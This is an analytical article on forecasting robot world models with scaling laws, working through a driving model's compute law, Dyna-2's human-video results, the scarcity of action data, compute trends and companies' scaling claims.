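Forecasting with a scaling law requires estimating how much data and compute developers will have, and what the resulting loss means for the model's users. World-model developers could use much more compute than they do now, but recordings of robots are scarce, so several teams have turned to video of people doing everyday tasks. The largest of these projects has published results for up to a million hours of video.

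### A worked example from driving

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how good a driving model could be in three years. Of the three laws that Besnier and colleagues fitted, the one for compute is the right choice, because a developer with a growing budget will increase both model size and exposure:

L = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

C is in units of 10¹² FLOPs. The team's forecast from this law implies that their 9-billion-parameter model used roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

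The forecaster then has to estimate how fast compute will grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Over three years, compute would grow 125-fold at the first rate and about 16-fold at the second, and the law predicts that the loss would fall by 0.0118 and 0.0078 respectively.

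The law has already been too optimistic once, because the 9-billion-parameter model achieved only 63% of the predicted improvement over the 1.1-billion-parameter one. A cautious forecaster would also work out what happens if the next increase falls short by as much. Starting from the measured loss of 0.0781, there are four results:

| | 16 times the compute | 125 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
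| The full predicted improvement | 0.0703 | 0.0663 |
| 63% of it | 0.0732 | 0.0707 |

Fast growth with an over-optimistic law leads to almost the same loss as slow growth with an accurate one. The true uncertainty is larger, since the study gives no ranges for the floor or the exponent. The forecast also assumes that repeated footage stays nearly as useful as new footage. If model size and training exposure grow by the same factor, the model with 125 times the compute would train on each clip about 17 times.

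The last step is to convert the loss into something a user cares about. For models with at least 135 million parameters, each 0.001 fall in the loss lowered the VideoMAE score, a measure of video quality where lower is better, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. The four forecasts imply a score between about 42 and 68, compared with 75.9 for the current model. A company that wants to test self-driving software in the model can't use these scores to forecast how often the model would predict a collision correctly. That would require measuring how accurately models of several sizes predict collisions.

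### Dyna-2: from 1,000 to a million hours

In August 2026, the robot company Dyna Robotics published a technical report on Dyna-2, and gmagazine reproduces the report's main figures. Dyna-2 is a world-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a policy built by adapting a world model or video model to produce actions. During training, Dyna-2 learns to remove noise from both future video and future actions. When it controls a robot, it generates only the actions.

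Dyna trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. Each set contained the smaller ones and had the same mix of sources. The company then measured the squared error of the predicted actions on 100 hours of other human video and on recordings of 39 robot tasks. The model had seen no robots in training. Finally, Dyna trained each version further on up to 10 hours of robot data per task and scored it on 14 tasks with real robots:

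| Hours of human video | Action error, people | Action error, unseen robots | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

With D in hours, Dyna fitted these laws:

error on people = 0.0691·D^(−0.0184)

error on unseen robots = 0.306·D^(−0.0713)

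Ten times as much video cuts the error on people by about 4%, since 10^(−0.0184) is 0.96. It cuts the error on unseen robots by about 15%, since 10^(−0.0713) is 0.85. Halving the error on unseen robots would take about 17,000 times as much video.

The result for robots is impressive, because the model learned about them entirely from watching people. But the laws are a poor basis for extrapolation. Each is fitted to only four data points and includes no floor below which the error cannot fall. The robot error also fell unevenly, by 3% over the first tenfold increase in data, 29% over the second and 6% over the third. A power law fitted to the first three results predicts an error of 0.108 at a million hours. The error actually fell from 0.124 to 0.117, only about 45% of the predicted improvement.

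A power law with a floor of about 0.053 fits the four published values for the error on people more closely than Dyna's law does. It predicts that another tenfold increase in video would lower this error by about 1%, compared with 4% under Dyna's law. This curve isn't reliable either, because it has three constants fitted to only four rounded values, but the data don't rule it out.

Smaller studies of human video have fitted yet another curve. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that validation loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, for up to 20,854 hours, and that this loss strongly correlated with performance on real robots. *Motus2* (2026) gives a law of the same kind for 2,000 to 20,000 hours:

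error = 0.101 − 0.005·ln D

The logarithmic law can't hold forever, since it reaches zero at about 600 million hours. A power law through the same end points differs from it by less than 1% inside the tested range, but at a million hours the logarithmic law gives 0.032 and the power law gives 0.037.

### One task in fourteen

No version of Dyna-2 trained on 100,000 hours or less turned the lockbox key, but the version trained on a million hours succeeded 90% of the time. The published scores for individual tasks seem to come from 10 to 12 attempts each, so the 90% is imprecise, but chance can't explain a jump of this size. A forecaster extrapolating from the first three results would have predicted 0%.

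If the mean score is a simple average over the 14 tasks, the lockbox jump alone added 6.4 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours. The average for the other 13 tasks rose from 22% to 30%, then to 48%, and then only to about 50%. Most of the improvement in the error on unseen robots also came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

A robot's success rate on a task can jump suddenly while its accuracy on each movement improves steadily. If turning a key takes ten precise movements in a row, improving the robot's accuracy on each one from 60% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.6% to 90%. Dyna's measure of precision, the share of predicted actions within a tight tolerance, rose by half over the whole range. Developers would forecast success at such tasks better by measuring and extrapolating the reliability of the individual movements.

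### Why exponents are not comparable

Dyna's exponents are not directly comparable with the much larger 0.23 that Yue, Salia and colleagues found for behaviour cloning on 3D games, because the game study measured how fast the loss falls towards a floor, while Dyna fitted the whole error. Fitting the same four results with a floor of 0.053 raises the exponent for Dyna-2's error on people from 0.018 to about 0.3.

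The exponent also depends on the error measure, since squaring an error doubles its exponent. Dyna scored the same four models on the same human video using four measures. With ten times as much video, squared error improved by 4%, absolute error by 3%, the share of predictions within a loose tolerance by 5%, and the share within a tight tolerance by 15%.

Comparing two exponents can mislead even when they describe the same kind of error. Dyna-2's exponent for robots is four times its exponent for people, but its error for robots started almost three times as high, so additional data had more error to remove.

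A better comparison is how much data or compute two methods need to reach the same result on the same test, or their success rates on the same task. For forecasting, the most useful comparison is the share of the predicted improvement that a larger run achieved, because this share has no units. It was 63% for the driving model and about 45% in the check on Dyna-2's robot error.

### The shortage of action labels

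To train a world model, developers need recordings that include the actions. In a game, the software records every button press automatically, which is how Pearce and colleagues obtained 8.6 years of play, or about 75,000 hours. Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the commands, so each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot.

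RoboJEPA's 23 public datasets contain only 6,692 hours of robot operation. Companies have more data. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) cites a report on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 whose title mentions over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories.

Video of people is easier to collect but shows only the results of their actions. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna estimated the missing labels by tracking hands in 3D and recording wrist position and whether the hand was grasping. Tracking errors probably contribute to the floor, because the model can't predict them.

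*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a robot world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, which its developers believed was the largest dataset for world models at the time. They used latent actions instead of hand tracking. A network compares neighbouring frames and summarizes the change between them in a short list of numbers, which the world model receives in place of the action. The model can therefore train on unlabelled video, but it must later learn how a particular robot's commands correspond to the latent actions.

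One of Dyna's experiments suggests that unlabelled video is useful in itself. The company kept the labelled data at 50,000 hours and added video from which the model learned only to predict future frames:

| Hours of unlabelled video added | Action error on unseen robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 |
| 50,000 | 0.120 |

The error on people rose by 4%, so the additional video helped only when the body was unfamiliar. This is some of the best evidence that predicting video teaches a model something that transfers to robots. However, the baseline was weak, with an error of 0.340, nearly twice that of the main series at 1,000 hours. When Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 hours of video lowered the error by 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084.

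### How fast the data can grow

EgoScale used 20,854 hours of data, over 20 times more than earlier projects of its kind. Six months later, Dyna had 48 times as many hours as EgoScale. This growth is a poor basis for extrapolation because it comes from switching to cheaper kinds of data, which can't happen every year.

Dyna Robotics (2026) says there is a clear path to 10 million hours of footage. That would take about 5,000 people filming their work full time for a year, which a large company could pay for. First-person footage of hands at work is not widely available, although Dyna's co-founder Jason Ma argues that "action data is scarce, but video is everywhere". topicqueue reports that Dyna obtained its footage from data partners and its own operations.

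The amount of raw video is already comparable to the amount of text used to train language models. A million hours of video at ten frames a second would come to about 9 trillion tokens with the *Bleeding Edge* study's smaller tokenizer. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest AI models train on tens of trillions. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a trillion video tokens contain much less new information than a trillion text tokens.

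Hours also don't measure how varied the data is. In experiments with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) found that varied data led to better generalization than the same number of hours of repeated tasks. A company that pays 5,000 people to pack boxes would collect 10 million hours, but most of them might add little. Dyna kept the mix of sources constant in its experiment, so its law describes growth with the same variety. Forecasters should discount its predictions if new footage comes from fewer kinds of places and tasks.

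### Compute: a third of GPT-3

The largest runs in published scaling studies of world models are small by the standards of language models. The figures for language models and for the Cosmos model, a video model fine-tuned on robot recordings, come from Epoch AI:

| Training run | FLOPs | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bleeding Edge*, 894 million parameters | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1/200 |
| Driving, 9 billion parameters | about 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1/180 |
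| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 9.5 × 10²² | 1/3 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned on DROID (2025) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a known compute figure in Epoch AI's data, using about 5,300 times as much compute as the largest RoboJEPA run. Developers have already trained a world model, Cosmos, with about 15 times the compute of any run in these scaling studies, but one model isn't enough to fit a scaling law.

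Epoch AI concludes that compute is not the main constraint on robot manipulation, since the largest models in that field typically use about 1% as much compute as frontier models elsewhere. A laboratory with enough chips could therefore increase the compute for a world model a hundredfold in one step, without waiting for better hardware. If compute instead grew at the rate it has for language models, RoboJEPA's successors would match Grok 4's compute in a little over five years.

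They would also need more data. If model size and data grow equally, as in the corrected rule for language, 5,300 times the compute requires 73 times as much data. For RoboJEPA, that means almost 500,000 hours of robot operation, or about 240 people operating robots full time for a year. A large company could afford this too. Recording in enough different homes and workplaces, with enough different robots, would be harder.

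Growth at the frontier may also slow. Training compute is growing faster than the supply of new chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Training compute can also grow if developers take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. These limits matter little for a world model that uses a third of GPT-3's compute, but they would matter for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

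### What companies mean by "scales"

In September 2026, World Labs introduced Atlas, a model that generates and reconstructs 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says that the company trained a series of increasingly large models, that each new level of compute "unlocked new model capabilities", and that it is confident future models will continue the trend. The announcement gives no curve, exponent or compute figure for the series. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* notes that World Labs published no paper, model card or code with the announcement.

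The claim may well be true, and the finished Atlas model did better than its competitors in World Labs' tests of camera control and 3D reconstruction. But those tests compare Atlas with other models, not with smaller versions of itself, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate what ten times the compute would achieve. Almost any future improvement would be consistent with the claim. World Labs could turn it into a law that others could check just by publishing the compute and reconstruction error for each model in the series.

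Dyna Robotics did publish a fit, so readers can see where its publicity goes beyond the evidence. Its press release describes the gains from more human video as smooth and predictable, with no plateau, but 79% of the total fall in robot error came from one of the three increases in data. The release also says success rates in high-precision manufacturing rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%. As topicqueue points out, that result is for a single task, and the average over the 14 tasks reached 53%.

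Dyna-2 met the quality standard in 87% of cases at sites where Dyna's models had never worked before, compared with 46% for the company's earlier model, Dyna-1. This is the result that matters most to customers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from more data, because the two models have different designs.

### An optimistic and a sceptical forecast

In an optimistic forecast, Dyna's law holds for another tenfold increase in data. At 10 million hours, the action error on unseen robots would be about 0.097, compared with 0.117 now. The mean score on the 14 tasks has risen by an average of 11 points per tenfold increase, so it would reach about 64%. Some tasks that now fail every time would start to work, as the lockbox task did. Compute would grow as fast as it has for language models, which would remove about half of the driving model's excess loss in three years. Unlabelled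 video would make up for the shortage of robot recordings.

A sceptic would give more weight to the latest results. If the next tenfold increase in human video helps only as much as the last one, the robot error will fall only to 0.110, and the tasks other than the lockbox will gain about two points on average. If compute grows with the supply of chips and the law again predicts too low a loss, the driving model's loss will fall to about 0.073 in three years. RoboJEPA may already be close to its floor, although only one of its two fits suggests this.

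For human video, the sceptical forecast looks more likely, because the robot error and the scores on 13 of the 14 tasks improved much less over the last tenfold increase in data than over the one before. But this forecast depends heavily on a single model, and a badly tuned run at a million hours would produce the same pattern. For compute, the optimistic growth rate is plausible because world models start so far below the frontier. The benefits of that compute are less certain, since the largest driving run fell well short of its forecast. Dyna could test its own law, at a cost that is low by its standards, by publishing a prediction for 3 million hours before training the model.
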